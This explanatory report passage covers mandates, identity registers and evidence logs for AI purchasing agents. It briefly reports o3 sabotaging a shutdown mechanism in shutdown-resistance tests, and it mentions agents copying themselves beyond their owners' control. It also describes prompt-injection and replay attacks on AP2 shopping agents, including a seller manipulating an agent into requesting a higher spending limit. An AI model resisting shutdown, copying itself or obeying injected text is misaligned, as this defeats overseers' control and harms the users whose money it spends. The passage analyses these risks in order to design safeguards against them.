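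| Provable Authority | The system records the principal's grant and issues a credential for each transaction | The control system and the payment gateway | Reservation before each payment | Expiry or a new record, which the system looks up before each transaction |

### Taking authority back

Suppose Alder notices at 9:50 that its agent is behaving strangely and revokes the mandate. In Mandato, the revocation is a signed message sent to every proxy. A proxy whose revocation data are older than a set limit denies all requests. This is safe, but an outage in the revocation service could stop all of Alder's purchasing.

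Blackburn and colleagues set the permitted age of the data according to the risk. A recent signed snapshot is enough for a small payment to a known supplier, while a new payee or an irreversible transfer requires a live check. AP2 relies mainly on mandates that expire quickly. The example mandates in its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* last one hour. The documentation recommends that shopping agents let users manage their active mandates, but leaves it to others to define how users would do this through an outside wallet.

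Even a short delay in detecting a revocation can be expensive if the mandate doesn't limit total spending. If a proxy may use revocation data that are 15 minutes old, an agent that sends a €4,000 order every two seconds could place 450 orders, worth €1.8 million, after Alder revokes its mandate. A €20,000 limit on total spending would stop the agent after five orders.

Revocation affects only later orders, not those Birch has already accepted. There is also a good case for protecting Birch if it checked a snapshot within the permitted age and found the mandate valid. Alder agreed when it chose the system that a revocation might not appear in snapshots immediately, and Birch could not have known about it.

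### Little has been measured

Racioppi's main target is for the proxy to add no more than 5% to a tool's typical running time in 95% of automatic decisions. For a tool that takes one second, that is 50 milliseconds, which would hardly matter even in a two-second exchange like Alder and Birch's. Waiting for a person would matter much more, so Racioppi also plans to measure how long people take to confirm requests and how often they give up. Blackburn and colleagues illustrate their system with scenarios but give no performance figures.

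AP2 has attracted more outside scrutiny but little visible use so far. For *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) wanted to test version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, but they found no complete public deployment and had to build their own. AP2 is also an optional part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through AI agents. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, it becomes active only if both the seller and the buyer's platform support it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is taking over further work on AP2, which may help adoption.

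Rates of failure in ordinary use are therefore unknown. According to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), most existing security analyses concern AP2 and x402, a protocol for cryptocurrency payments. Fewer flaws are known in other protocols, perhaps only because fewer people have looked for them.

### Does a valid mandate prove intent?

A valid signature shows that somebody with the right key signed certain limits. Those limits can differ from what Alder wanted, so the AP2 documentation claims too much when it promises "non-repudiable proof of intent".

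An error can first arise when the agent drafts the mandate. Suppose Alder's purchasing manager types "get enough valves for the spring and don't overspend". Under AP2, the shopping agent turns this into figures and asks the manager to approve them. If it drafts a mandate for 10,000 valves and €40,000 and she approves it without reading it, the mistaken order will come with a valid mandate. Alder would then be worse off than with no mandate, because Birch could point to Alder's approval of those exact figures. But the approval step gives a person at Alder one chance to catch the mistake, which the original exchange did not.

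Even clear instructions can be entered wrongly as data. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, so €5,000 is 500000, although an example in the same documentation uses 100.50. The total budget field seems to use whole currency units, so an engineer who entered 500000 in both fields might give the agent a budget of €500,000. The approval screen should therefore show amounts in the form people normally read.

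Instructions hidden in text that an agent reads can also cause it to draft a bad mandate. This attack is called prompt injection. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent it, and relies on the mandate's limits to contain the damage. Aviv and colleagues describe how Debi and colleagues tested a shopping agent modelled on the first version of AP2. Malicious text changed how the agent ranked products and made it leak user data, even though the mandates were signed.

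Aviv and colleagues' own analysis of version 0.2 lists 48 threats. They rate eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and they demonstrated all eight on their test system. In one, a user wanted to spend at most $50 on a camera. Misleading information from a dishonest seller led the agent to request a limit of $80, and the user approved it. The seller then charged $80, and every signature was valid. The ratings assume no extra safeguards, and the researchers built the system they attacked, so the tests establish that such attacks are possible but not how common they would be. The researchers sensibly propose that ordinary software outside the AI model compare the draft with the user's stated limit, and that the approval screen show the exact maximum and any missing restriction.

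Replaying a genuine mandate can also produce an unwanted result. If Alder signs a mandate for 1,000 valves and somebody uses it ten times, Alder gets 10,000. According to Aviv and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found that version 0.1 of AP2 let mandates be reused or attached to a different transaction without detection. Version 0.2 ties each closed mandate to one checkout. Unless an open mandate allows repeat purchases, an agent may not use it for another purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the previous purchase. However, this rule depends on the buyer's software. Payment firms may reject overlapping mandates but do not have to. Birch should keep its own list of the mandates it has accepted and refuse duplicates.

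Finally, an order can be within the mandate's limits and still be wrong. Suppose Alder's agent orders 1,200 valves for €4,800 instead of 1,000 for €4,000. The Mandato mandate in the table would permit this, and Birch could use it as evidence that Alder had authorised the order. Racioppi concedes that such constraints limit "authority, not judgment". Alder could prevent the mistake by specifying exactly 1,000 valves, but then somebody would have to sign a new mandate for every different quantity, which would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

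A mandate is more useful as proof of what Alder did not authorise. The €5,000 limit is strong evidence that nobody at Alder wanted to spend €40,000, if the limit existed before the order. Alder holds the signing key, so it could sign a stricter mandate afterwards to escape a bad deal. A qualified time stamp on the mandate from before the order, or a copy that Birch received before then, would show that the limit came first.

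### If Birch could have checked

Suppose Alder had a valid mandate with a €5,000 limit, and Birch's software accepted the €40,000 order without checking the mandate. AP2's specification doesn't cover dispute resolution, so a court would have to decide whether Birch could still rely on the order by applying the general rules on mistake, attribution and, by analogy, apparent authority. The answer should depend mostly on how easily Birch could have found the limit.

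If Alder attached the mandate to the order, Birch is in a weak position, because the order contradicts the mandate. Birch's software ignoring the attachment is no better an excuse than a clerk failing to read it.

If the order contained only a reference to the mandate, the result should usually be the same where checking the mandate is quick and normal in the trade. AP2 requires sellers to verify the checkout mandate before they complete a sale. If most sellers follow a technical specification, a court can treat it as evidence of what a reasonable seller does, even though it is not a law. But if the mandate was in a database that Birch had no reason to know about, Birch should be able to rely on the order. Otherwise sellers would have to search for hidden limits before every sale.

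Birch might also decide not to support mandates, and AP2 has an error message that sellers can use to tell the buyer's agent this. If Alder's agent receives this message and orders anyway, Alder has chosen to go without the protection and should normally bear the risk. But this rule rewards sellers for not installing the check. A marketplace could avoid that by requiring all its sellers to support mandates.

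Buyers have a reason to keep their spending limits secret. If Birch learns that Alder will pay up to €5,000 for 1,000 valves, it may quote €5 each instead of €4, which would cost Alder an extra €1,000. AP2 reduces this risk by sending the spending limit to the payment firms and only the limits on goods and sellers to Birch. But Birch can hardly be at fault for ignoring a spending limit that Alder hid from it. In the valve case, Birch would still have seen the quantity, which is enough to expose the error.

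A good compromise is a service that confirms whether an order is within Alder's authority without revealing the limit. Birch would send the hash of the signed checkout, and the service would return a signed yes or no. Blackburn and colleagues propose a similar design, in which the other party receives the decision and only as much proof as it needs. The service would have to be online whenever the agents trade, and Birch would need to keep the signed answer in case of a dispute.

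### A legal act or an access setting?

Racioppi models the mandate on a contract in the Italian Civil Code under which one person acts for another, and argues that signing the file is itself a legal act. Racioppi later calls this reading "an alignment claim, not settled doctrine". The caution is justified, because Alder's mandate cannot be a contract with its purchasing agent when software has no legal personhood.

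The file can still have legal effects, depending on what Alder does with it:

- If it stays on Alder's proxy, it is an access setting and a piece of evidence. It does not bind Birch, which has never seen it.
- If Alder sends it to Birch, it is a statement about which orders Alder intends to honour. A court can consider it when deciding whether Birch could reasonably treat the €40,000 order as an offer.
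- If the two companies include it in a framework agreement, the limit becomes a term of their contract.
- If Alder gives it to Dover, the company that buys on its behalf, it can be a genuine delegation, because Dover can accept duties and pay damages.

It also matters who signed the mandate, because the person who applied Alder's seal may have been an IT administrator with no authority to spend €5,000. Blackburn and colleagues deal with this by tracing each grant back to a company record of who may approve what. In their example, a finance director with authority over payments of up to $100,000 grants the procurement agent its $5,000 limit.

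AP2 accepts weaker evidence in one of its two models. In that model, the company that provides the agent obtains the user's approval on its screen and signs the mandate with its own key. Birch would then have the provider's assurance that somebody at Alder approved, but no signature from Alder. That may be adequate for buying shoes, but for an industrial order Birch should ask for Alder's own seal, or for proof that Alder authorised the provider to sign for it. The EU's proposed business wallets may eventually offer a standard way to supply that proof.

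Alder can remove much of the remaining doubt with one plain sentence stating that it is not bound by any order outside the mandate's limits. Birch's lawyers would understand the sentence, though its software would not need it, and the companies could agree to it before their agents start trading.

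## Finding the legal person behind an agent

A signed mandate helps Birch only if someone behind it can owe €40,000. Software cannot owe money, so Birch needs a legal person, meaning here a human being or an organisation that can own property and be sued. Alder is easy to find because its seal names it. The legal person behind Cedar, the AI agent that took €40,000 from Birch for steel that never arrived, is much harder to find because Cedar's profile names no owner.

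*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) divides the evidence a claimant needs into two links, one connecting the action to an agent and the other connecting the agent to a legal person, which a court then puts together. If Cedar signed its offer of steel, Birch has good evidence that the offer was signed with Cedar's key, but nothing that connects the key to an owner.

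He and colleagues argue that other safeguards cannot replace the missing link. Logs may record everything Cedar did, a bad reputation may warn its next customer, and technical limits may prevent some frauds, but none of these gives Birch someone to sue. They are right about claims for money, although Birch would have preferred a warning before it paid.

### Copies, mergers and deletions

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI agent speed up his home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI knocks on his door because one of the agents has used a defence contractor's network without permission. The name in the logs, "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", identifies a product but not the person who was using it. Nobody admits to running that agent, and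 some of the others no longer exist.

Cedar's owner could cause similar trouble in three ways:

- **Copying.** The owner gives another firm a copy of Cedar, including its private key. Both copies now produce the same signatures, so the signature on the steel offer does not show which firm's copy made it.
- **Merging.** Two firms combine their agents' memories and instructions in a single agent that sells for both. Knowing who owned the original agents does not settle which firm sold the steel.
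- **Deletion.** The owner deletes Cedar an hour after Birch pays. Birch can still verify the signature on the offer, but the software and logs that might have led to the owner are gone.

People can also hide behind false names and shell companies. Arbel and colleagues say it is "millions of times easier" to start another copy of an AI model than to steal an identity or create a company. They did not measure this, but the difference is certainly large. They add that even honest owners have a reason to be hard to trace, because they may be liable for their agents' mistakes.

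The remedy is to record the legal person behind a key before the agent uses it, and to keep the record where the owner cannot delete it. A copy of the agent with a different owner needs its own key, and a merged agent needs a new record. Existing designs differ mainly in who keeps the record and who may read it.

### European Business Wallets

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a law on European Business Wallets. A business wallet is software in which a company keeps verified proof of its identity and shows it to others. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the version that went to national ministers in June. Under that version, Alder's order could work like this:

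1. A qualified trust service provider or a public body checks Alder against official registers. It then issues data with Alder's official name and its European Unique Identifier, a number that EU company registers already use.
2. Alder's wallet provider sends the Commission an entry for a European Digital Directory, with Alder's name, identifier, country and digital address. The provider must recheck the entry at least every 72 hours.
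3. Birch's software looks Alder up through the directory's machine-readable interface.
4. Alder's wallet adds a qualified seal and time stamp to the order and sends it through a built-in qualified registered delivery service, which brings the delivery presumptions with it.

Wallets must support automatic use, so Alder's agent could trigger the last step by itself. Alder would also no longer have to find out which delivery service each supplier uses, as long as the supplier has a wallet.

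The text mentions AI agents only briefly. Recital 28 lists "agentic AI" as a use that later technical specifications might support. For now, a wallet user must be a natural or legal person, so Alder could not register its purchasing agent as a user with its own role. As with registered delivery today, the order would identify Alder but not the agent that placed it.

The wallet also would not establish what the agent was allowed to do. A wallet owner can give its users different roles, and the wallet must detect expired or excessive authorisations in real time. But according to recital 18, these authorisations are technical and do not create, limit or otherwise affect a power of attorney or legal mandate. If Alder's wallet stops its purchasing manager from sending orders above €5,000, but she has legal authority to spend €50,000, she can still place a €50,000 order by telephone.

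The Council of the EU's draft of 22 May lists this rule among the last changes, made to address member states' remaining concerns. Governments presumably did not want a software setting to alter their national law on representation. A wallet could still hold separate, verified proof of a power to represent Alder, and Birch should ask for it if authority matters.

The Council adopted its negotiating position on 9 June (Teraz.sk, *Rada EÚ prijala rokovaciu pozíciu k téme obchodných peňaženiek*, 9 June 2026) and aimed for a political agreement by the end of 2026 (Telecompaper, *European Council adopts position on business wallet proposal*). Parliament and the Council do not appear to have reached one by early December. Once the law takes effect, the Commission will have a year to adopt most of the technical standards, so companies will probably not have wallets before 2028.

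Adoption may be the larger problem. The Council's text requires public bodies to accept wallets, but says only that businesses "should be able to use" them. In this respect the plan is more like Germany's De-Mail, which failed, than Italy's PEC, which companies had to join.

### China's two-agency system

China has built a national system that hides an agent's owner from everyone the agent deals with but lets a legal authority find the owner. He et al. helped create it. The first author runs a company that co-developed the platform and holds shares in the joint venture that operates it, and the others work for state institutions involved in the system. Their claims about its benefits therefore warrant some caution, although they are unusually frank about its weaknesses.

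Suppose Mei, a designer in Shanghai, wants an agent to buy materials for her:

1. She opens an app from the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The app redirects her to an identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The service verifies her identity, including by a facial check.
2. The ministry sends SIC a reference number instead of her name. SIC always receives the same number for Mei, but other organisations receive different ones.
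3. SIC gives Mei a digital identifier. She installs SIC's connector software on her own computer and registers her agent's public key.
4. SIC issues a credential that links the agent's key to her identifier. The credential contains neither her name nor the reference number.
5. When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof that a verified person stands behind it. The service keeps the proof as a record, but cannot learn who that person is.

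If Mei's number is 7314, only the ministry can match that number to her, and only SIC can match it to her agents. He and colleagues call this "split-knowledge binding". To trace an agent, a legal authority first orders SIC to hand over the number and then orders the ministry to name the person, so only that authority sees both matches.

The ministry verifies Mei only once, but she must link each further agent separately, except for sub-agents that use the same connector as their parent. These share the parent's key, so a signature does not show which agent acted. This would be a bigger problem for an engineer looking for a fault than for a claimant, because the key is linked to Mei either way.

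Companies go through a state register of organisations instead of the ministry. He and colleagues say little about this route because company identities are already largely public. The privacy benefit is therefore mainly for individuals, and Alder would gain little.

Using the system is voluntary under current law. The operators planned to open it to the public in the third quarter of 2026. The paper by He and colleagues was written before then, so it cannot confirm the launch and contains no usage figures. They promise to publish data later, including the number of traces if officials allow it. They warn that a count of zero traces would not prove the system deters misuse, since it might only mean that few people use it.

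### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued.

Each A-corp would have a unique digital certificate, and only acts that carry it would count as the A-corp's. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant other agents narrower permissions. Owners would have to disclose their identity, and a sale of the A-corp would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

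This deals with copying and deletion. If Cedar were an A-corp, any copy with permission to use the certificate would bind the company, so it would not matter which copy offered the steel. Birch could also sue Cedar after the owner had deleted all the software involved. A stolen certificate would cause the same problems as any other stolen key.

Arbel and colleagues want the A-corp to solve a second problem. They call the link between an AI system's acts and a human being "thin" identity, which is what Birch needs. "Thick" identity distinguishes AI agents from one another by their goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the agents themselves. They think this is necessary because an owner cannot foresee or monitor everything an agent does. They illustrate the difficulty with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment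 will never deter Betty. Similarly, penalising one copy of an AI model may not affect another.

Their solution relies on the A-corp holding the money and computing power that an agent needs to achieve almost any goal. A lawsuit could take these away, so an AI manager would have a reason to obey the law and to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps whose managers shared control with the wrong agents would go bankrupt, leaving those with coherent goals.

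The theory is plausible for a capable agent with long-term goals, but it has little direct evidence. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt warned that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models treat the survival of a copy as partly their own, but it is far from showing that an AI manager would pay a steel bill to protect its company's bank balance.

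Birch's more immediate worry would be whether the A-corp could pay. Arbel and colleagues intend the A-corp to protect owners' other property from their agents' mistakes, but would hold owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Suppose Alder puts its purchasing agent into an A-corp with €5,000, and the agent orders €40,000 worth of valves. Birch could win its case and still collect only €5,000, unless it proved that Alder was at fault. Birch would lose the other €35,000, though it had no say in choosing the agent. Ordinary limited companies create the same risk, and suppliers deal with it through credit checks, guarantees and payment in advance. Suppliers would need these for A-corps too, or the law could require each A-corp to carry insurance.

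### Registering the agent itself

Blycha and colleagues propose a register of agents instead of a new kind of company. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), each agent has an entry that names the legal person responsible for it and the capacity in which that person acts. Before the agent does anything significant, software checks the act against machine-readable legal documents. The software records the agent, the version of the rule, the decision, the time and a hash of the data.

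Ordinary security software controls what an agent can access but doesn't check whether it has legal authority to act. Blycha and colleagues point out that an order above the spending limit uses the same permitted connection to a supplier as an order within it. Such software would therefore have let Alder's €40,000 order through.

Under AULA, the owner also decides in advance how often an agent may copy itself, on which machines, and whether the copies may make further copies. Each copy needs its own entry under the original's and may not have wider powers than the original. If the owner revokes the original's authority, the copies lose theirs too.

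The system separately records when an agent's authority ended and when its software stopped. If Alder revoked its agent's authority at 10:00:00 and the last copy stopped at 10:00:06, the record would show that an order placed at 10:00:04 came from software that was still running but had no authority. Whether Birch could still rely on that order would depend on the rules of attribution, but the companies would not have to argue about the sequence of events.

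These controls work only if the software that creates copies takes part. Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre, and a copy made this way is unlikely to register itself. They list participants outside the framework as one limitation, and leave the register's governance and real-world testing as open questions.

One proposal is for organisations to admit only registered agents. Banks that now block outside agents might admit them if they trusted the register. But if most banks then insisted on registration, it would be compulsory in practice, even if it were optional by law.

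| Design | What the record identifies | Who can find the legal person | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Business Wallets | The company, but not its individual agents | Wallet owners, their authorised users, wallet providers and national authorities, through the directory | Proposed law |
| China's identity layer | Each linked agent, except sub-agents that share a key | Only a legal authority that compels both agencies | Built, with launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
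| A-corp | A company that AI agents run | Potentially anyone, because owners must disclose their identity | Academic proposal |
| AULA | Each agent and each copy | Businesses that deal with the agent can check its record | Proposed architecture |

### Who should be able to see the owner?

An open record lets Birch check a seller before paying, but it also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. If Mei's agent had to give her name to every shop it visited, the shops could build a profile of her and perhaps adjust their prices. A business cannot leak or sell a name it never had, as He and colleagues argue. But withholding the name protects people only partly, because an agent's public address stays the same everywhere. Several shops could pool their records of one agent, and if an agent books dentist appointments for a single family, those bookings soon reveal who the family is.

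Hiding the owner's identity puts victims at a disadvantage. If Cedar belonged to the Chinese system, Birch could not look up Cedar's owner and would have to persuade a legal authority to order a trace. He et al. accept this disadvantage in order to protect privacy.

It is less clear which victims would reach that stage. He and his colleagues count breach of contract among the harms that tracing should remedy, but they also warn that a power meant for serious crime might wrongly spread to civil disputes. If authorities traced agents only for serious crime, Birch might find a fraudster but not a customer who failed to pay. Birch should therefore refuse credit to an agent whose owner it cannot name.

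State surveillance is the strongest objection to the Chinese design. Both agencies belong to the same state, which can lawfully compel them. Only legal procedure restrains them, because the software does not block improper requests. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to review a whole trace. The system does not notify the person traced. SIC can also see that all of Mei's agents belong to number 7314, and it can block them at the request of authorised government agencies. He et al. say that her right to appeal is unsettled.

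They argue that the split still protects Mei against many lesser threats. A data thief or corrupt official at one agency would get only half the connection, and a full trace takes two separate orders, each of which should leave a record. They concede that a cryptographic scheme requiring several key holders to cooperate to reveal a name would resist abuse better. But it would mean rebuilding the national identity service, and the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway.

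He and colleagues conclude that their design is defensible only where courts credibly constrain the authority that traces people. They decline to judge whether China meets that condition. The paper shows that such a system can be built, but gives people in China little reason to trust it, because every remaining safeguard against the state depends on that condition.

EU law forbids the issuers of personal identity wallets from tracking users without their permission. But as He and colleagues point out, under the current technical design a credential carries the same issuer signature every time its holder shows it, so an issuer that saw the signature again could recognise the holder. If business wallets worked the same way, an issuer that obtained records from sellers could find out where Alder buys its valves. The Commission can still prevent this when it sets the technical standards.

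An open record is better for trade between companies, because company names are mostly public already and a seller has good reason to know who will pay. Private individuals have a stronger claim to keep their identity hidden unless a court reveals it, at least in countries with independent courts.

### Straw owners

An agent's verified owner may still not be the person who operates it. Suppose Cedar's operator pays a student €100 to pass the facial check, then links 500 agents to the student's identity, which works out to 20 cents per agent. A trace would correctly lead from Cedar to the student, who has no money and has never heard of Birch.

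He and colleagues expect a black market in such identities, because other real-name systems have produced one. They admit that verifying each person only once makes the fraud cheaper, and that finding the real culprit may take an ordinary investigation, though the student might be able to identify whoever paid the €100. Repeating the facial check after, say, every tenth agent would be a sensible compromise. Most honest users would never notice, but the operator would have to bring the student back about 50 times.

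Companies can also serve as fronts. A newly formed company with no money could pass the identity check for a business wallet, because the check establishes only that the company exists. The Council's text encourages providers to consult the EU's linked registers of beneficial owners, which record the people who ultimately own or control a company. Checking them would make it harder to hide behind a chain of companies, but the registers can also list straw owners, who stand in for the real ones.

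The same weakness affects A-corps. Arbel and colleagues report that the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would be useful mostly for crime. They reply that A-corps would help prevent crime by tying AI agents to known owners. If some countries offered laxer rules, governments could still make compliance a condition of access to their markets and to computing power. This is a reasonable answer for large A-corps, which need both, but a small fraud needs little computing power and only one customer. Paying for the steel on delivery would protect Birch better against that kind of fraud.

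### Small users and unregistered agents

Every register excludes some honest people. The Chinese system requires a facial check, and He and colleagues acknowledge that face recognition has failed more often for some groups than others. Anyone the check wrongly rejects cannot link an agent and may lose access to services that require a linked agent.

Under the Council's text, sole traders could use the registered delivery service through their personal identity wallets, at "reasonable and affordable prices", without creating a separate business identity. Businesses from outside the EU could also get a business wallet if a provider could verify their identity with a high level of certainty, which may be difficult for a small workshop in a country with a poor company register.

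Credentials may also not be accepted abroad, because no agreement currently obliges one country to recognise another's agent identities. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong legal safeguards will refuse trace requests from countries without them, unless the requests go through equivalent legal process. A proof from Mei's agent might therefore satisfy a shop in Shanghai but be of little use to Birch.

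Cedar's owner would not register. Birch cannot use a register to find such an agent, but the missing entry can make the agent look suspicious. If 95 of Birch's 100 suppliers have a verified entry, Birch can refuse to pay the other five until they get one. If only ten have an entry, Birch would lose most of its suppliers under the same policy. Voluntary registration is therefore least useful at the start, when attracting members matters most. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to be insufficient and want the law to require registration.

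Lawmakers could require a verified legal person behind any agent that receives more than, for example, €1,000. This rule would have covered Cedar. Requiring one behind every agent would be excessive, because someone whose assistant buys a €10 e-book poses little risk. Like a mandate's spending limit, the threshold should also apply to the total over a period, which payment companies can calculate but Birch cannot.

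## Contesting the record: presumptions, logs and burdens of proof

Suppose Birch sues Alder for €40,000, and the two companies had no agreement that Alder would not be bound by orders outside the mandate. Alder could deny liability in six ways. Each depends on a record, and often one company needs the record while another has it. The table assumes the dispute reaches a court in the EU.

| Alder's denial | Who must prove what | Most useful record | Who holds it |
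|---|---|---|---|
| The agent was not ours | Alder must disprove the origin if the order has a qualified seal or came by qualified delivery. Otherwise Birch must prove it | Seal certificate, delivery evidence, any entry in an agent register | Birch, the trust service provider, the register |
| A thief used our key | The same, so with a presumption Alder must prove the theft | Log of the device that holds the key, time of any revocation request | Alder or its key provider |
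| Somebody altered the message | Alder must disprove integrity if a presumption applies. Otherwise Birch must prove the text | The sealed order | Both companies |
| The agent exceeded its authority | Alder must prove that the limit existed before the order and that Birch knew or should have known of it | Time-stamped mandate | Alder, and Birch if Alder sent it |
| Somebody deceived the agent | Alder must prove the deception and its effect, and usually that Birch caused it or should have noticed | Everything the agent read, and the model version | Alder and the agent's supplier |
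| The order was an obvious mistake | Alder must prove the mistake and that Birch had reason to know | Earlier orders, log of Birch's sales agent | Mostly Birch |

### What Alder would have to show

To claim that the agent belonged to somebody else, Alder has to dispute either the link from the order to the agent or the link from the agent to Alder. The strength of the first link depends on how often the agent has to prove its identity. He et al. describe a range from one proof per connection to one per message. With one proof per connection, Birch can show that Alder's agent logged in at 9:58, but not that it sent a particular order at 10:00. A proof with every call, as in the Chinese system, gives better evidence but also makes it easier to track everything an agent does.

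Anyone who claims that a key was stolen needs evidence beyond the fact that keys are sometimes stolen. If Alder keeps its key in separate hardware that counts the seals it makes, Alder can compare that count with its own order log. Suppose the hardware made 4,812 seals in a day and the order system requested 4,811. The extra seal supports Alder's claim, although a dishonest employee could also have made it. If the numbers match and the valve order is among the requests, the claim will almost certainly fail.

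A claim that the message was altered is the easiest denial to test. If Alder sealed the order, anyone can check the seal to see whether the text has changed. Without a seal or qualified delivery, each company may produce a different text from its own database, and the court then has to decide which system it trusts more.

A mandate in Alder's files proves the limit on the agent's authority, but the defences described earlier mostly depend on what Birch knew or should have known.

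Deception is harder to prove because Alder must show what caused the agent's decision. Suppose Alder suspects that hidden instructions in a supplier's e-mail led the agent to order 10,000 valves. If Alder has kept the e-mail, the agent's other inputs and access to the same model version, it can rerun the decision 100 times with the e-mail and 100 times without it. If the agent orders 10,000 valves in 90 of the runs with the e-mail and in none of the others, the e-mail almost certainly caused the error. Without the records and model access, Alder could only ask the agent why it placed the order. The answer would be weak evidence, because the model would generate a plausible explanation whether or not it was true.

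The best evidence that a mistake was obvious may be a line in Birch's log, such as "likely quantity error". Alder cannot see that log unless Birch hands it over. American courts can order broad disclosure before trial, whereas German courts usually require a party to identify the document it wants. If Birch has deleted the log, an American federal court may presume that the contents were unfavourable to Birch, but only if it finds that Birch meant to deprive Alder of them. Routine deletion after 30 days would probably not show that intent.

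### Logs that reveal tampering

The operator of an ordinary log can edit it, so Birch has little reason to believe Alder's. Mandato, Racioppi's proposed system for enforcing mandates, uses a log designed to expose later changes. For every attempted action, it records the time, the action, the mandate that applied, the result of each check and the decision. It can store hashes in place of sensitive values, and Alder can reveal the values later if necessary. Each hash should include a random number, because otherwise an outsider could find an order's price by hashing every likely figure.

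Three techniques protect the log:

1. **Chaining.** The hash of each entry covers the entry itself and the previous entry's hash. If Alder later changes entry 500, its hash changes, so entry 501 no longer fits, and neither does anything after it.
2. **Summarising.** At intervals, the software combines the hashes of a batch of entries into one hash, using a structure called a Merkle tree.
3. **Anchoring.** An outside provider time-stamps that one hash. Mandato's target design uses a qualified time stamp, with the legal presumptions that this brings in the EU.

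Anchoring is essential because Alder could change the log and then recalculate the whole chain, which would take an ordinary computer only seconds for a million entries. But Alder could not make the new chain match a hash that an outside provider had already stamped.

In a Merkle tree with eight entries, the software hashes each entry and then combines the hashes in pairs: 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6, and 7 with 8. It combines the four results into two, and those two into one, called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the batch, Alder gives Birch the entry and three hashes: the one for entry 4, the one for entries 1 and 2, and the one for entries 5 to 8. Birch hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final result matches the time-stamped root.

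Each doubling of the batch adds only one hash to the proof. A batch of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A list of all the entries' hashes would take about 34 megabytes. The proof also keeps Alder's other business private, because Birch sees only one entry and 20 hashes it can't interpret.

### What such a log cannot show

The log can prove that nobody has changed an entry since it was made, but not that the entry was correct. If the purchasing agent enters a total of €4,000 at 10:00 for an order worth €40,000, the chain will preserve the wrong figure.

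Operators can also leave entries out of a log before anchoring it. If Alder anchors its log every hour, it could delete an embarrassing entry at 10:20, rebuild the chain and have the altered version time-stamped at 11:00. Racioppi acknowledges this weakness and suggests anchoring more often or having another party sign as well. Anchoring every minute would take 1,440 time stamps a day and still leave up to a minute for tampering, which is enough time for software to alter the log.

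A second signer is more useful where one exists. Birch has its own copy of the order, so Alder gains nothing by deleting it. Each agent could also include the latest hash of its own log in every message, which would give each company evidence if the other rewrote its log. But nobody outside Alder sees the instruction to buy 1,000 valves or the e-mail that may have misled the agent. Those entries, which matter most for the denials about authority and deception, also depend most on Alder's honesty.

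Mandato is designed to prevent gaps in the log by sending every action through its proxy. Racioppi plans to crash the proxy and check whether the log still contains every action that reached a supplier's system. Racioppi also plans to measure how long an outsider needs to verify a million entries.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Some companies will have to keep logs whether or not they expect a dispute. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help detect risks and monitor how the systems work. The Act also requires companies that supply or use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

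The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Buying valves is not on the list, so Alder's agent would normally fall outside Article 12. The article would also be an incomplete model for commercial evidence, because it does not require hash chains or outside time stamps, and six months is short for a contract dispute. In Germany, for example, a seller usually has three years to sue for the price, counted from the end of the year. Alder and Birch should keep their logs for at least that long.

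### Horizon: when the computer's owner brings the case

The British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette.

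Some of the shortfalls were false. In 2015, a postmistress tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which created a shortfall of £24,000. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely. A hash-chained log might have exposed the remote changes, but it would have preserved the three false transfers along with the real one.

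Until its repeal in 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended repeal in 1997 because sound prosecutions could fail on this technical point. The Post Office had also wanted the change, according to the Law Gazette. Since the repeal, courts have presumed under the common law that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

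This presumption is formally weaker than the one for a qualified seal, but it can still be almost impossible to rebut. A defendant need only produce some evidence of a fault, and the prosecutor must then prove that the computer was reliable. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence in their files. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* says more generally that people are unlikely to have the evidence they need without access to the system.

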